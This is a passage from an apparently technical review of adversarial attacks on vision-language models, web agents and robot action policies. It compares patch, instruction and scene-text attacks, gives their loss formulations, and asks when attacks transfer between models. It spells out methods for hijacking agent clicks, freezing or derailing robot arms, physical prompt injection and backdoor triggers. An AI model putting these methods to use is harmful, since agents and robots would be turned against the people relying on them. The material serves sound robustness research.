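Gupta and colleagues then ran 100 test images through vision-language models of equal width and compared the activations at several stages. No two models had similar activations just after the projector, but by the last layer of the language model, activations were highly similar in models that shared a language backbone.

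They then skipped the encoder and projector, optimising the visual tokens directly against the language model, and these attacks did transfer. This is consistent with the measurements, even though the attack enters at the stage where the models were least alike, because the measurements show where each projector places ordinary images. An attacker who writes the visual tokens directly bypasses the victim's projector, so transfer depends only on whether the two language models respond to the same vectors in the same way. The attack therefore resembles a soft prompt moved between related language models, and it needs the same control of the victim's computation.

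### Image attacks that do transfer

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that others, including Hu and colleagues in 2025, had already made image attacks that transfer between vision-language models, but point out that those attacks had different aims from the jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues. Some targeted a particular output for a particular image, some provoked toxic text in general, and some relied on changes to a picture's meaning. Gupta and colleagues leave open which of these differences matters, but suggest that an image meant to override a model's behaviour on any request may be especially specific to one model, and so more like a representation-space attack.

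The results on commercial models are hard to reconcile with a general rule that adversarial images don't transfer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a picture slightly so that a model would respond as if it were looking at a different picture chosen by the attacker. They optimised the alterations on three surrogate versions of CLIP, a public model that places images and captions in a shared space, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6.

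Two earlier attacks averaged only 36.2% and 44.0% on the same ten models with the same three surrogates, so the large improvement came from how Nie and colleagues optimised the image. They used features from several late layers of CLIP instead of only the last, and favoured changes that had a consistent effect across the surrogates. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the attack more than the victim models, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a different optimisation might have changed their findings.

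Nie and colleagues used CKA to help choose layers. They found that some pairs of late layers in one of the CLIP surrogates and the open model InternVL-3.5 were more similar than the two final layers. CKA ignores rotation, but this matters less here than it did for soft prompts, because a pixel attack doesn't need the two models' representations to share an orientation.

A universal image attack can also transfer. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (*X-Transfer Attacks*) found a single perturbation that deceived various CLIP encoders and downstream vision-language models across different images and tasks. So using one image for many requests can't by itself explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks failed to transfer.

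Attacks still do not transfer reliably between different encoders. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide transfer into two steps. A perturbation optimised on one encoder must also disturb the victim's encoder, and that disturbance must then persist through the projector and the language model and change the answer.

To see why this happens, they mapped which parts of an image different models relied on most. For each pair of models, they took each model's top 20% of image squares and divided the number of squares in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was 0.16 and 0.10 between SigLIP, one of OpenVLA's two encoders, and two versions of CLIP. It was 0.11 between the vision-language model LLaVA and each of the same two versions. Two random selections of 20% would score about 0.11, so most of these overlaps were no better than chance. An attack that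 concentrates on the squares its surrogate relies on may therefore miss the ones the victim model relies on.

The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.22 when Zhang and colleagues instead selected the squares most relevant to a caption of the image. Covering those squares damaged the models' descriptions more than covering random squares. An attack that concentrated on those squares transferred better to both open and commercial models than earlier encoder-based attacks did.

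### Transfer within and between model families

The experiment most similar to a robot attack involved web agents, programs that view screenshots of a website and click on things for a user. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered one picture on a page, such as a product photo, so that the agent would click on the pictured item instead of the one it would otherwise choose. They optimised the picture with full access to a single vision-language model, using a loss on the part of the model's output that determines the click. In robotics terms, this is an action-guided input attack that targets a particular wrong action. They then tested the same picture on other models.

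| Surrogate | Victim | Relationship | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | same lineage | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | same lineage | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | same lineage | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | same lineage | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | same lineage | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | same lineage | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | different family | 23.8% |
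| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | different family | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | different family | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | different family | 4.5% |

Han and colleagues included only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without the attack, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision. With one of the agents, Phi-3 Vision chose the attacker's item in 92.3% of tasks, so the attack kept most of its effect after the upgrade to Phi-3.5.

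Attacks transferred between model families rarely succeeded, but they did have a partial effect. Han and colleagues also measured the probability each victim model assigned to the attacker's command. When they moved a picture from Phi-3 Vision to LLaVA-1.5, the typical probability of each token in the command rose from about 28% to 41%, though the agent made the attacker's choice only 4.5% of the time. For Phi-3.5 Vision, it rose from about 11% to 81%. The command became more probable in all four tests between families, but usually not enough to change the click. This partial effect might matter more for a robot, where a small bias can build up over many steps.

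These results differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues partly because the attackers had different goals. An attack that makes a model recognize a different scene has to change visual features that any competent model needs, and Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks on digit classifiers transferred when both models represented the relevant difference similarly. A universal jailbreak has to make a language model abandon its refusals across many unrelated requests, and there is no obvious reason why two models that learned to describe pictures would share that weakness. Han and colleagues' goal was also modest, since the agent only had to pick another item from a short list.

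The number of surrogates seems to matter less than how closely they are related to the victim. Schaeffer and colleagues got no transfer using eight unrelated models, but nearly complete transfer in most cases using eight close relatives of the victim. Han and colleagues needed only one surrogate when it came from the same lineage as the victim, where models largely share vision encoders and image preprocessing.

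However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks can fail to transfer between models that share an encoder. A shared encoder may also be unnecessary, since Nie and colleagues used only CLIP to build attacks that worked on commercial models. But the companies don't disclose which encoders those models use, so some may be closely related to CLIP.

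## How well do attacks optimised on the robot's actions work?

An attacker with a robot policy's weights can optimise a patch against its action output and make the policy fail in nearly every trial. The same patch often works on closely related policies but has much less effect on others. Attacks on the written instruction are harder to assess because ordinary rewording already disrupts some policies. Few experiments have tested whether text that works as an attack on one robot policy also works, unchanged, on another.

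### Three ways to spoil a movement

Wang and colleagues designed three attack objectives for policies that, like OpenVLA, output movements as bins. A standard attack from image classification only lowers the probability of the correct bin, so it may cause just a harmless shift to the next bin.

Their untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) takes the size of the error into account. For each chosen dimension, the attacker finds the end of the range that lies farthest from the correct movement. The attacker then averages the values of all the bins, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and optimises the patch to bring that average closer to the far end:

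average action = sum over bins of (probability of bin × value of bin)

loss = (average action − farthest value)²

If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct movement is 0.2, the farthest value is −1. A patch that makes the policy split its probability equally between −1 and 0.2 moves the average action to −0.4 and reduces the loss from 1.44 to 0.36. The average is easier to optimise with gradients than the most probable bin because it changes smoothly with the pixels, while the most probable bin changes in jumps.

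The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) uses only the three changes of position in the robot's action. Its loss falls as the arm's movement turns away from the correct direction and as the distance between the actual and correct movements grows. The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) raises the probability of action bins the attacker picks. In the main experiments, the target was zero movement.

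The table shows how often OpenVLA failed, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, when the attacks targeted the three changes of position. Wang and colleagues made one set of patches using a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long, and another using the original OpenVLA and pictures of real robots. They tested both sets on the four versions fine-tuned for LIBERO.

| Patch | Made on the LIBERO-Long version | Made on the original OpenVLA |
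|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Standard classification attack | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA, zero movement | 100% | 86.6% |

With a LIBERO version as the surrogate, even the standard attack caused almost total failure, so UADA could not raise the failure rate much. UADA pushed the arm further off course, by 17.9% of the largest possible error compared with 11.4% for the standard attack. This difference mattered more when the surrogate was the original OpenVLA, because the standard attack then lost about a fifth of its effect while UADA still caused every trial to fail.

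Failure rate is a poor measure of control because the targeted attack can steer one component of the robot's movement quite closely without always ruining the task. Holding one of the rotations at zero caused only 67.6% of trials to fail, because a robot can pick up a bowl without that rotation. Wang and colleagues also tried to force movement along one axis to values such as 0.5 or −1, on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy's output came within 0.05 to 0.13 of the target on average, but at most 88% of trials failed.

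On a real arm, a UADA patch caused failure in about 43% of trials of tasks that the policy otherwise completed.

### Why these patches tend to fit one model

Every policy attacked in the table is derived from OpenVLA. Wang and colleagues also tried their patches on LLaRA, a separately developed policy, in a different simulator. The failure rate rose from 10.0% to at most 16.3% on the easiest tasks, and from 66.2% to at most 76.4% on the hardest. The largest rise at any difficulty was 15.3 percentage points. They reported no random-noise control for LLaRA, so some of these small rises may have occurred with any patch in the image.

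Some of the patches came to look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training pictures show a single robot from a few camera positions, so the policy learns to rely on how that robot looks. A patch that resembles a joint could then mislead the policy about where the arm is. If so, the patch should work best on policies trained with a similar arm and camera. Wang and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and didn't test this prediction, but they describe the patches as model-specific.

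Another reason to expect poor transfer is that an action loss is computed at the surrogate's output. Its gradient passes through the whole model, including the action head, so the optimisation can exploit quirks in any part of it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, ran the three attacks on other designs. OpenVLA failed in 94% to 100% of trials, but SpatialVLA, which divides movements into bins differently, failed in 39% to 55%. They could not run UADA or UPA on π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens, because both losses need ordinary bins. This suggests that they optimised new patches for each policy. If so, the results measure how hard each policy is to attack rather than how well a patch transfers.

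The attacks may have had almost no effect on the two newer policies, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. Under TMA, π0-FAST failed about 25% of trials, and the failure rates under attack include failures that would have happened anyway. For another experiment in the same paper, Li, Zhao and colleagues trained versions of the policies to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the SpatialVLA versions failed 39% to 43% of trials, and the π0-FAST versions failed 22% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the extra training may have made the policies worse.

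FreezeVLA, an image attack meant to stop the arm from moving, provides better evidence that other designs are vulnerable. The arm stayed still throughout 95% of trials with OpenVLA, 73% with SpatialVLA and 60% with π0-FAST. Ordinary failures are unlikely to explain these figures, because a policy that merely does badly at a task normally keeps moving. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's greater vulnerability to its simple action bins. That may be part of the reason, though SpatialVLA also uses bins.

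### Why flow-matching policies looked robust

π0 turns random noise into movements in ten denoising steps, and early tests found it much harder to disrupt than OpenVLA. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that the attacks were at fault. When they optimised a patch to disturb only the first denoising step, π0 failed almost every task it could otherwise complete.

The patch is in view during all ten steps, and the final movement is the sum of their contributions:

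final actions = initial noise + 0.1 × (v₀ + v₁ + … + v₉)

Here v₀ is the direction computed at the first step and v₉ is the direction computed at the last. An attacker who optimises the final actions therefore adds up ten gradients, one for each step. If one gradient would brighten a pixel and another would darken it, they partly cancel.

Tae and Lee measured this cancellation for a loss that sums the change in direction at each step. The cosine between the gradients for the first and last steps was about −0.35, so the two pulled the patch in partly opposite ways. They also calculated how much of the combined gradient survives:

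surviving share = length of the summed gradient / sum of the gradients' lengths

Two equally long gradients with a cosine of −0.35 would leave a share of 0.57. For all ten steps, the measured share was 0.45.

A patch aimed at only the first step broke 99.8% of the tasks π0 could otherwise complete, more than patches aimed at the first three steps (77.5%) or the first five (79.7%). Aiming at any one of the first six steps broke nearly all of these tasks, but aiming at one of the last four had almost no effect.

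An error early in denoising has more steps left in which to affect the final actions. Tae and Lee showed π0 the patch at a single denoising step and a clean picture at the others. When the patch appeared at an early step, the error in the direction shrank at first, then grew about threefold by the end. The later steps start from actions that are already wrong, so a clean picture doesn't fully correct them.

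Cancellation is probably only part of the explanation. When Tae and Lee used a standard method for reducing conflict between gradients, the five-step attack improved from 77% to 100%, but the ten-step attack improved only from 14.9% to 30.9%. Changing the late steps may also have little effect on the movement, in which case including them in the loss would waste part of the optimisation.

Their main comparison used patches in the view of the wrist camera. Each figure is the share of otherwise solvable LIBERO tasks that the robot failed, averaged over three runs:

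| Patch | Where the loss sits | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no loss | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA, adapted | final actions | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | vision features | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | first denoising step | 99.8% | 99.3% |

DRIFT computes its loss inside the action generator, so it is still action-guided, though it doesn't use the finished movement. Its patch covered about 2% of the wrist image for π0 and 8% for π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0. EDPA, a feature-guided attack from 2025, used a larger patch for both models. Tae and Lee optimised the patches on LIBERO-Spatial and used them unchanged on the other LIBERO suites.

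UADA averaged 30.5% on π0.5, but its results were very uneven. On LIBERO-Spatial, the mean was 34.7% and the standard deviation was 46.2 points, which is consistent with one run where the attack nearly always worked and two where it almost never did. Optimising a patch with a loss on the final actions can apparently produce a strong attack on π0.5, but not reliably. Tae and Lee also had to rewrite UADA for a policy that doesn't sort actions into bins, and they gave every attack the same optimisation budget, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

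In five recorded trials with π0, DRIFT's patch made the robot close its gripper too early, after about four control steps on average, compared with 46 without the patch. The arm then kept moving, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. Attention weights from one task suggest that the patch caused this by diverting the model's attention. The small region it covered received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image, compared with 1.7% without the patch.

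DRIFT's patches transferred poorly even between π0 and its successor, π0.5. A patch made on π0 made π0.5 fail 8.9% of tasks, barely more than the 6.5% for random noise of the same size. A patch made on π0.5 made π0 fail 24.7%. Both policies are vulnerable at the same stage of denoising, but attacking them requires different patches. All these tests ran in simulation.

### Attacks on the instruction

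Text attacks seem more likely to transfer, since two policies given the same instruction receive the same words. Text suffixes have also transferred between some vision-language models, though unevenly.

Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, adapted Zou and colleagues' suffix method to robots, optimising text to make a policy output a chosen movement instead of a harmful answer. They reported that such text could elicit the full range of actions from commonly used VLAs. Text inserted at the start of a trial often kept its effect over many later steps, even as the camera image changed. This persistence is plausible because the policy receives the altered instruction again at each step.

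These results don't extend to every VLA. When Li, Zhao and colleagues used this method to keep the arm still, it worked in 79% of trials on OpenVLA, 7% on SpatialVLA and none on π0-FAST. They probably optimised new text for each policy, which would mean the method itself is weak against the newer designs. If they instead reused the text optimised for OpenVLA, that text hardly transferred.

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of attack, collectively named VLA-Fool, on one fine-tuned OpenVLA. Text optimised with gradients caused an average failure rate of 79%. Failure rates ranged from about 40% to 74% for four variants that kept the instruction readable, for example by making references vaguer or adding a negation. Appending meaningless computer code, without any optimisation, caused 82% of trials to fail.

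Some of these failures had causes other than the attack. Yan and colleagues did not report a failure rate for unaltered inputs, but Wang and colleagues measured 23.5% for similar versions of OpenVLA. Trials also ended after 200 steps. On LIBERO-Long, six other VLAs took more than 320 steps on average with no attack, so the step limit alone may account for many of the failures there.

Changing an instruction can also change the task. If an edit replaces "red" with "blue" and the robot correctly picks up the blue object, the simulator still records a failure. Yan and colleagues found that instructions further in meaning from the original caused more failures on LIBERO-Spatial, which would be expected if some edits removed information the robot needed.

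Text attacks therefore need a control like the random-noise patch, and a harmless paraphrase can serve as one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, reworded OpenVLA's instructions while trying to preserve their meaning, and its failure rate on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 14.4% to 52.4%. The four readable attacks of Yan and colleagues caused 33% to 50% of trials to fail on the same suite. The test conditions differed, but there is little sign that those attacks did more than ordinary rewording. The unrestricted gradient attack probably did, since it caused 74% of trials to fail.

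The fine-tuned OpenVLA is unusually sensitive to changes in its instructions because its training for each suite used only ten, one per task. After Li, Tan and colleagues trained it further on reworded instructions, a paraphrase no longer reduced its success. When the further training used the original wording, a paraphrase still reduced success by almost as much as before.

Yan and colleagues also changed the picture and the words together. They measured the similarity between each image square and each word in the policy's embeddings, and maximised the change in those similarities:

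loss = average over squares and words of | similarity before − similarity after |

This feature-guided attack caused average failure rates of 95.6% to 100%. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking this correspondence is sufficient and necessary for failure. The evidence that it is necessary is weak, because they didn't show that a policy succeeds whenever the correspondence stays intact. The experiment also can't show that combining the two channels helps, because a patch on the robot's arm caused every trial to fail even with the words unchanged.

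### The same words can have different effects

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to a transfer test for instructions in *SABER*. They trained a small language model to edit instructions, rewarding it when an edit made π0.5 fail a task that the policy would otherwise complete. They then tested this attacker, which needed no access to the policy's weights, on new tasks with π0.5 and five other VLAs.

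Average success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. π0.5, the policy the attacker trained against, lost 16.7 percentage points, and the other five lost between 15.0 and 26.7, so the attack was about as effective on policies the attacker hadn't trained against. Each policy had only 60 trials, so the differences between them are unreliable. Attackers trained for other aims made the robots take 55% more steps or commit 33% more violations, such as collisions and excessive force.

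These results show that a way of editing instructions can transfer, but not whether one fixed text can. Training also did little to increase the drop in success. An untrained GPT-5 mini with the same editing tools reduced success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker, though the untrained model needed more than twice as many character changes. The policies may simply share a weakness to altered instructions.

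Text attacks reduce success more when the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. Wu and colleagues reduced success by 48.9 points on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, compared with 8.9 points on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object.

Li, Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave policies the wrong instruction for the scene. OpenVLA needed the right instruction on every suite, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 depended on it fully only on LIBERO-Goal, which was also the only suite where paraphrases hurt their performance. In *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), translating the instructions from English into nine other languages lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.9% to between 6% and 15%, but French instructions lowered its success on LIBERO-Object by less than one point.

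The same added words can affect policies very differently. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) appended two ordinary words to the instruction that named no object, direction or action. Two versions of SmolVLA, a small open VLA, lost about 32 and 76 points, while six other models lost at most 4.5. The SmolVLA models carried out a different task when told to, so they weren't simply ignoring the instruction.

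Unlike the two models in the earlier thought experiment, these policies don't respond identically to every input. Few studies have tested whether text attacks transfer between robot policies. Yan and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues applied prompts optimised on one model to others. But no one has yet made a broad comparison that tries the same text on unrelated VLAs and uses harmless paraphrases as a control.

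### Readable text in the scene

An attacker who can't edit the instruction may be able to place written text in the camera's view. The attacker doesn't need gradients to create this text, because it works through the model's ability to read.

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers with the requested object's name on them in simulated homes. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 usable episodes, and the robot often delivered the wrong object to the destination. The robot's software kept a map of the objects it had recognised, so a wrong label remained after the sticker was out of view.

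The 59 episodes came from a set of 1,199, most of which the robot couldn't complete reliably enough for a fair test. The robot's original object detector wasn't susceptible to written labels, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP and let it override the detector. The result shows what can happen in a system that relies on CLIP to name objects, but it doesn't measure the risk for household robots in general.

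Text can also interfere with a model that plans the robot's actions. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a real arm controlled by a GPT-4o agent refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained a phrase telling it to stop. The same agent ignored a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was still wet. These were individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rate. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 5,670 trials on three frontier models, but the models planned from still images and did not move a robot arm.

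All three systems use a vision-language model to recognise objects or write a plan, and leave the movements to other software. Their results may not apply to a VLA that converts pictures directly into movements. Iranmanesh and Liu note that OpenVLA's SigLIP encoder is also susceptible to misleading written labels. However, a wrong label matters less if the policy locates the bowl mainly by its position.

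## Does aiming an input attack at internal features make it transfer better?

Patches optimised on a surrogate's internal features often transfer better than patches optimised on its actions when the victim is closely related to the surrogate. In the clearest case, Lu and colleagues optimised a patch on the features of one version of OpenVLA, and it cut the success rate of a related policy, OpenVLA-OFT, from 98.25% to 5.75%. With patches optimised on the surrogate's actions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was still 41% or higher. The advantage is much smaller against π0, which comes from a different lineage.

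The idea comes from earlier work on image classifiers, where an attack optimised on a classifier's final answer tends to overfit that classifier. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) addresses this by adjusting a finished adversarial image to cause a larger change in one of the network's middle layers, even if the adjustment departs from the original attack's direction. The adjusted images fooled more of the other networks. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) listed several methods that transferred better by disturbing middle layers instead of the final loss.

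The case for trying this is even stronger for robot policies, because their outputs differ so much. OpenVLA and π0.5 have quite different action heads, but both use image features from a version of SigLIP.

### The victim computes its own activations

Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on activations rarely transfer unless the two models are geometrically aligned. These attacks are consistent with that finding because the attacker uses the surrogate's activations only to choose the colours of the patch. The victim receives an image and computes its own activations from it.

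In the rotated pair of models from earlier, A outputs its first activation and B outputs the negative of its second. Suppose a patch in the image moves A's activations from (2, 5) to (3, 5). The same patched image moves B's activations from (5, −2) to (5, −3), so both outputs rise from 2 to 3. By contrast, copying A's change of (1, 0) directly into B's activations had no effect on B's output.

For any image, the patch moves the features of both models by the same distance, because a rotation doesn't change lengths:

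‖φ_B(x + δ) − φ_B(x)‖ = ‖Q⁻¹( φ_A(x + δ) − φ_A(x) )‖ = ‖φ_A(x + δ) − φ_A(x)‖

A loss that measures only how far the features move therefore has the same value on both models, however they are oriented.

Real policies' features differ by more than a rotation, so a patch that displaces one model's features may barely disturb another's. Gupta and colleagues found that different vision-language models' features rarely have similar geometry just after the projector, where some of the robot attacks compute their loss. But many of the robot experiments use more closely related models, since the victim is often fine-tuned from the surrogate or from the same starting model.

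### Attacks on the encoder's features

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. It requires the weights that turn the image and the instruction into embeddings, but not those of the language-model backbone or the action head. Part of its objective measures how much the patch changes the similarity between each image square and each word of the instruction, much like the loss Yan and colleagues used.

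The rest of the objective is a contrastive loss, which compares the squares of the clean image with those of the patched one. For square i:

loss = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / sum over j of exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between clean square i and patched square j, and τ is a fixed scale. In an image with only two squares and τ = 1, if a clean square has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.3 to the other patched square, the loss is 0.44. If the patch changes those similarities to 0.2 and 0.6, the loss rises to 0.91, and the clean square now resembles the other patched square more than its own patched version. Raising this loss disrupts the link between features and places, which a robot needs to reach for an object.

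Xu and colleagues first tested patches made on each victim, then patches made on the model that victim was fine-tuned from. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | Patch made on the base model | Patch made on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
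| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

Xu and colleagues report that the base-model patches raised failure rates by about 50, 27 and 9 percentage points compared with no patch. Compared with random noise, the increases are about 28, 15 and 4.5 points, so the patch for π0 hardly transferred even from π0's own base model. They call EDPA model-agnostic because its loss doesn't depend on the action head or the type of robot. This let them run it on all three policies, but a single patch is not equally effective on all of them.

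Patches transferred better between tasks than between models. Patches made on LIBERO-Spatial caused OpenVLA to fail every trial on the other three suites, and they affected π0 about as much as patches made for each suite did.

On π0, the attack grew stronger when Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the contrastive loss and less to the similarity between squares and words. The word similarities may add little because, as Pang and colleagues suggest, the public vision-language models behind VLAs were trained on few robot scenes, so their embeddings of such scenes and of the matching instructions are poorly aligned even without an attack.

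*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks features a little further along, after the projector. For every camera frame, it searches for a faint pixel pattern that makes the projected features point in a different direction from those of the clean frame. The equations show that the attack changes the pixels, although the abstract describes applying perturbations directly to the projected features, which sounds like a representation-space attack.

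An attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255 raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.5% to 90.7%, and further optimisation raised it to 100%. With random noise of the same strength, the failure rate was about 25%. The attack's failure rate stayed close to 100% when it altered less than a tenth of the image, in the areas the encoder attended to most.

ADVLA is feature-guided, but it requires much more access than a patch does. The attacker has to compute a new pattern for each frame and insert it between the camera and the policy. Each frame needs several optimisation steps, which take about 0.06 seconds each on a high-end graphics card, while OpenVLA normally acts about every 0.17 seconds. Zhang and colleagues tested only versions of OpenVLA and computed the perturbations with each victim's own encoder, so their results don't show whether the perturbations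 transfer.

### UPA-RFAS

Lu and colleagues designed their attack specifically for transfer. Its full name is Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics, or UPA-RFAS. The attacker has the weights of one surrogate and optimises a single patch on four quantities together:

total = feature deviation + contrastive loss + attention loss + semantic loss

(Each of the last three has its own weight.)

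The feature deviation is the sum of the absolute changes the patch causes in the surrogate's projected features. The contrastive loss pushes each patched image's features away from those of its clean version. It has the same form as EDPA's contrastive loss but compares whole images instead of squares. Lu and colleagues rely on the feature deviation mainly for the size of the change in features, and on the contrastive loss for its direction.

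The attention loss rewards the patch when words in the instruction attend to it, and penalises extra attention to the rest of the scene. It covers only the words that already attend most to the image, which Lu and colleagues assume matter most for the action. The semantic loss moves the patch's features towards common words for actions and directions, and away from the current instruction. Both losses use the language-model backbone, so the full method needs more of the surrogate model than EDPA does.

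The method also deliberately makes the patch harder to optimise. For each training image, it first finds faint noise that cancels as much of the patch's effect on the features as possible, and then improves the patch with that noise present. Earlier work on classifiers found that attacks transfer better from surrogates trained to resist them. Retraining a whole VLA this way would take a lot of compute, so the noise is meant to imitate that training with less.

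### A lower bound on the victim's displacement

To justify enlarging the surrogate's features, Lu and colleagues assume that a linear map roughly predicts the victim's features from the surrogate's. Let z(x) be the surrogate's features for image x, and g(x) the victim's:

g(x) = z(x)A + e(x)

The matrix A is the same for every image, and e(x) is whatever the map fails to predict. A patch changes the surrogate's features by Δz, so it changes the victim's by:

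Δg = ΔzA + Δe

The smallest singular value of A, written σ_min, is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector, so ΔzA is at least σ_min times as long as Δz. If the unpredicted part changes by at most ε, it can cancel no more than ε of that length. This gives the bound:

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min‖Δz‖ − ε

With σ_min = 0.5 and ε = 1, a patch that moves the surrogate's features by 10 must move the victim's by at least 4, and one that moves the surrogate's by 20 must move the victim's by at least 9. In the rotated pair of models, A is a rotation with no prediction error, so σ_min is 1, ε is 0, and the victim's features move as far as the surrogate's.

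The guarantee disappears when σ_min is close to zero. Suppose A preserves the first of two features but shrinks the second to a hundredth of its size, so σ_min is 0.01. A displacement of 10 in the second feature becomes only 0.1 in the victim. With ε = 1, the bound is −0.9, which guarantees nothing because a length can't be negative. The same displacement in the first feature would carry over almost entirely. A real patch's effect on the victim therefore depends on which directions it moves the features in, and σ_min describes only the direction that A shrinks most.

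Lu and colleagues' own measurements suggest that σ_min may be very small. They fitted a linear map from the surrogate's visual features to a target's, and it accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's features (R² ≈ 0.654). They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the features vary together. The strongest pairs had correlations close to 1, from which they infer that the models share a low-dimensional subspace, with some features outside it. If the models share only a few directions, A carries over almost nothing from the others, so σ_min is close to zero.

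The paper doesn't report σ_min or ε, and the roughly 35% of variance left unexplained suggests that ε may not be small. ε could be larger for patched images, since the patch is optimised to produce unusual features. The paper also gives a single R² value rather than one for each victim, so it can't explain why some victims are more vulnerable than others.

The bound is even weaker for the quantity that UPA-RFAS increases, which is the sum of absolute changes in the features rather than the Euclidean length of the change. Converting between the two divides σ_min by the square root of the number of features. For a single OpenVLA token, which has 4,096 features, a σ_min of 0.5 becomes about 0.008.

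A patch can greatly displace the victim's features without changing its action. In the earlier example, Model A's readout is (1, 0), so changing the second activation by any amount leaves the output the same. This may have happened in Tae and Lee's test of EDPA, where π0.5 failed less often with an EDPA patch in view than with random noise. The bound is a reason to try feature-guided attacks, but only experiments can show whether displacing features makes the task fail.

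### Transfer from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT and π0

Lu and colleagues compared UPA-RFAS with six action-guided patches from Wang and colleagues' family of attacks. They tested the attacks on OpenVLA-OFT-w, a single policy trained on all four LIBERO suites; four OpenVLA-OFT policies, each fine-tuned on a different suite; and π0. The table shows average task success rates, so lower rates mean a stronger attack.

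| Victim | Surrogate's training data | No patch | Action-guided patches | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT-w | LIBERO-Long | 98.25% | 41.25–69.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT-w | Real robots | 98.25% | 65–91.25% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one per suite | LIBERO-Long | 97% | 60.75–78.25% | 43.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one per suite | Real robots | 97% | 84.5–90.25% | 61.5% |
| π0 | LIBERO-Long | 92% | 88.5–92% | 86% |
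| π0 | Real robots | 92% | 89–93.5% | 83.5% |

Lu and colleagues use "physical" to label results for patches made with a surrogate trained on real robots, the original OpenVLA, and with images from BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. All the victims in the table ran in the LIBERO simulator, so these rows show transfer from real images to simulated ones, not the effect of a printed patch in front of a real arm. In a separate demonstration on a real robot, the patch made every attempt at three tasks fail, but there were few trials and no random-patch control.

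UPA-RFAS has an advantage only on victim models other than the surrogate. When Lu and colleagues attacked the surrogate, OpenVLA, their UPA-RFAS patches reduced the success rate to between 0.5% and 2.75%, while the best action-guided patch reduced it to zero.

Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are to the surrogate's training tasks. On LIBERO-Long, the suite used to train the simulated surrogate, UPA-RFAS reduced the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT policy to 3% success, and four of the six action-guided patches did about as well. On the other three suites, the policy's success rate averaged 57% under UPA-RFAS and 80% under the best action-guided patch. Two action-guided patches lowered success slightly more than UPA-RFAS on LIBERO-Goal, one of those three suites, but by at most five points with 100 trials per suite.

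The comparison puts the action-guided patches at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues built their losses around action bins, which OpenVLA-OFT doesn't use. An action-guided attack designed for transfer would be a fairer comparison, but Lu and colleagues didn't test one.

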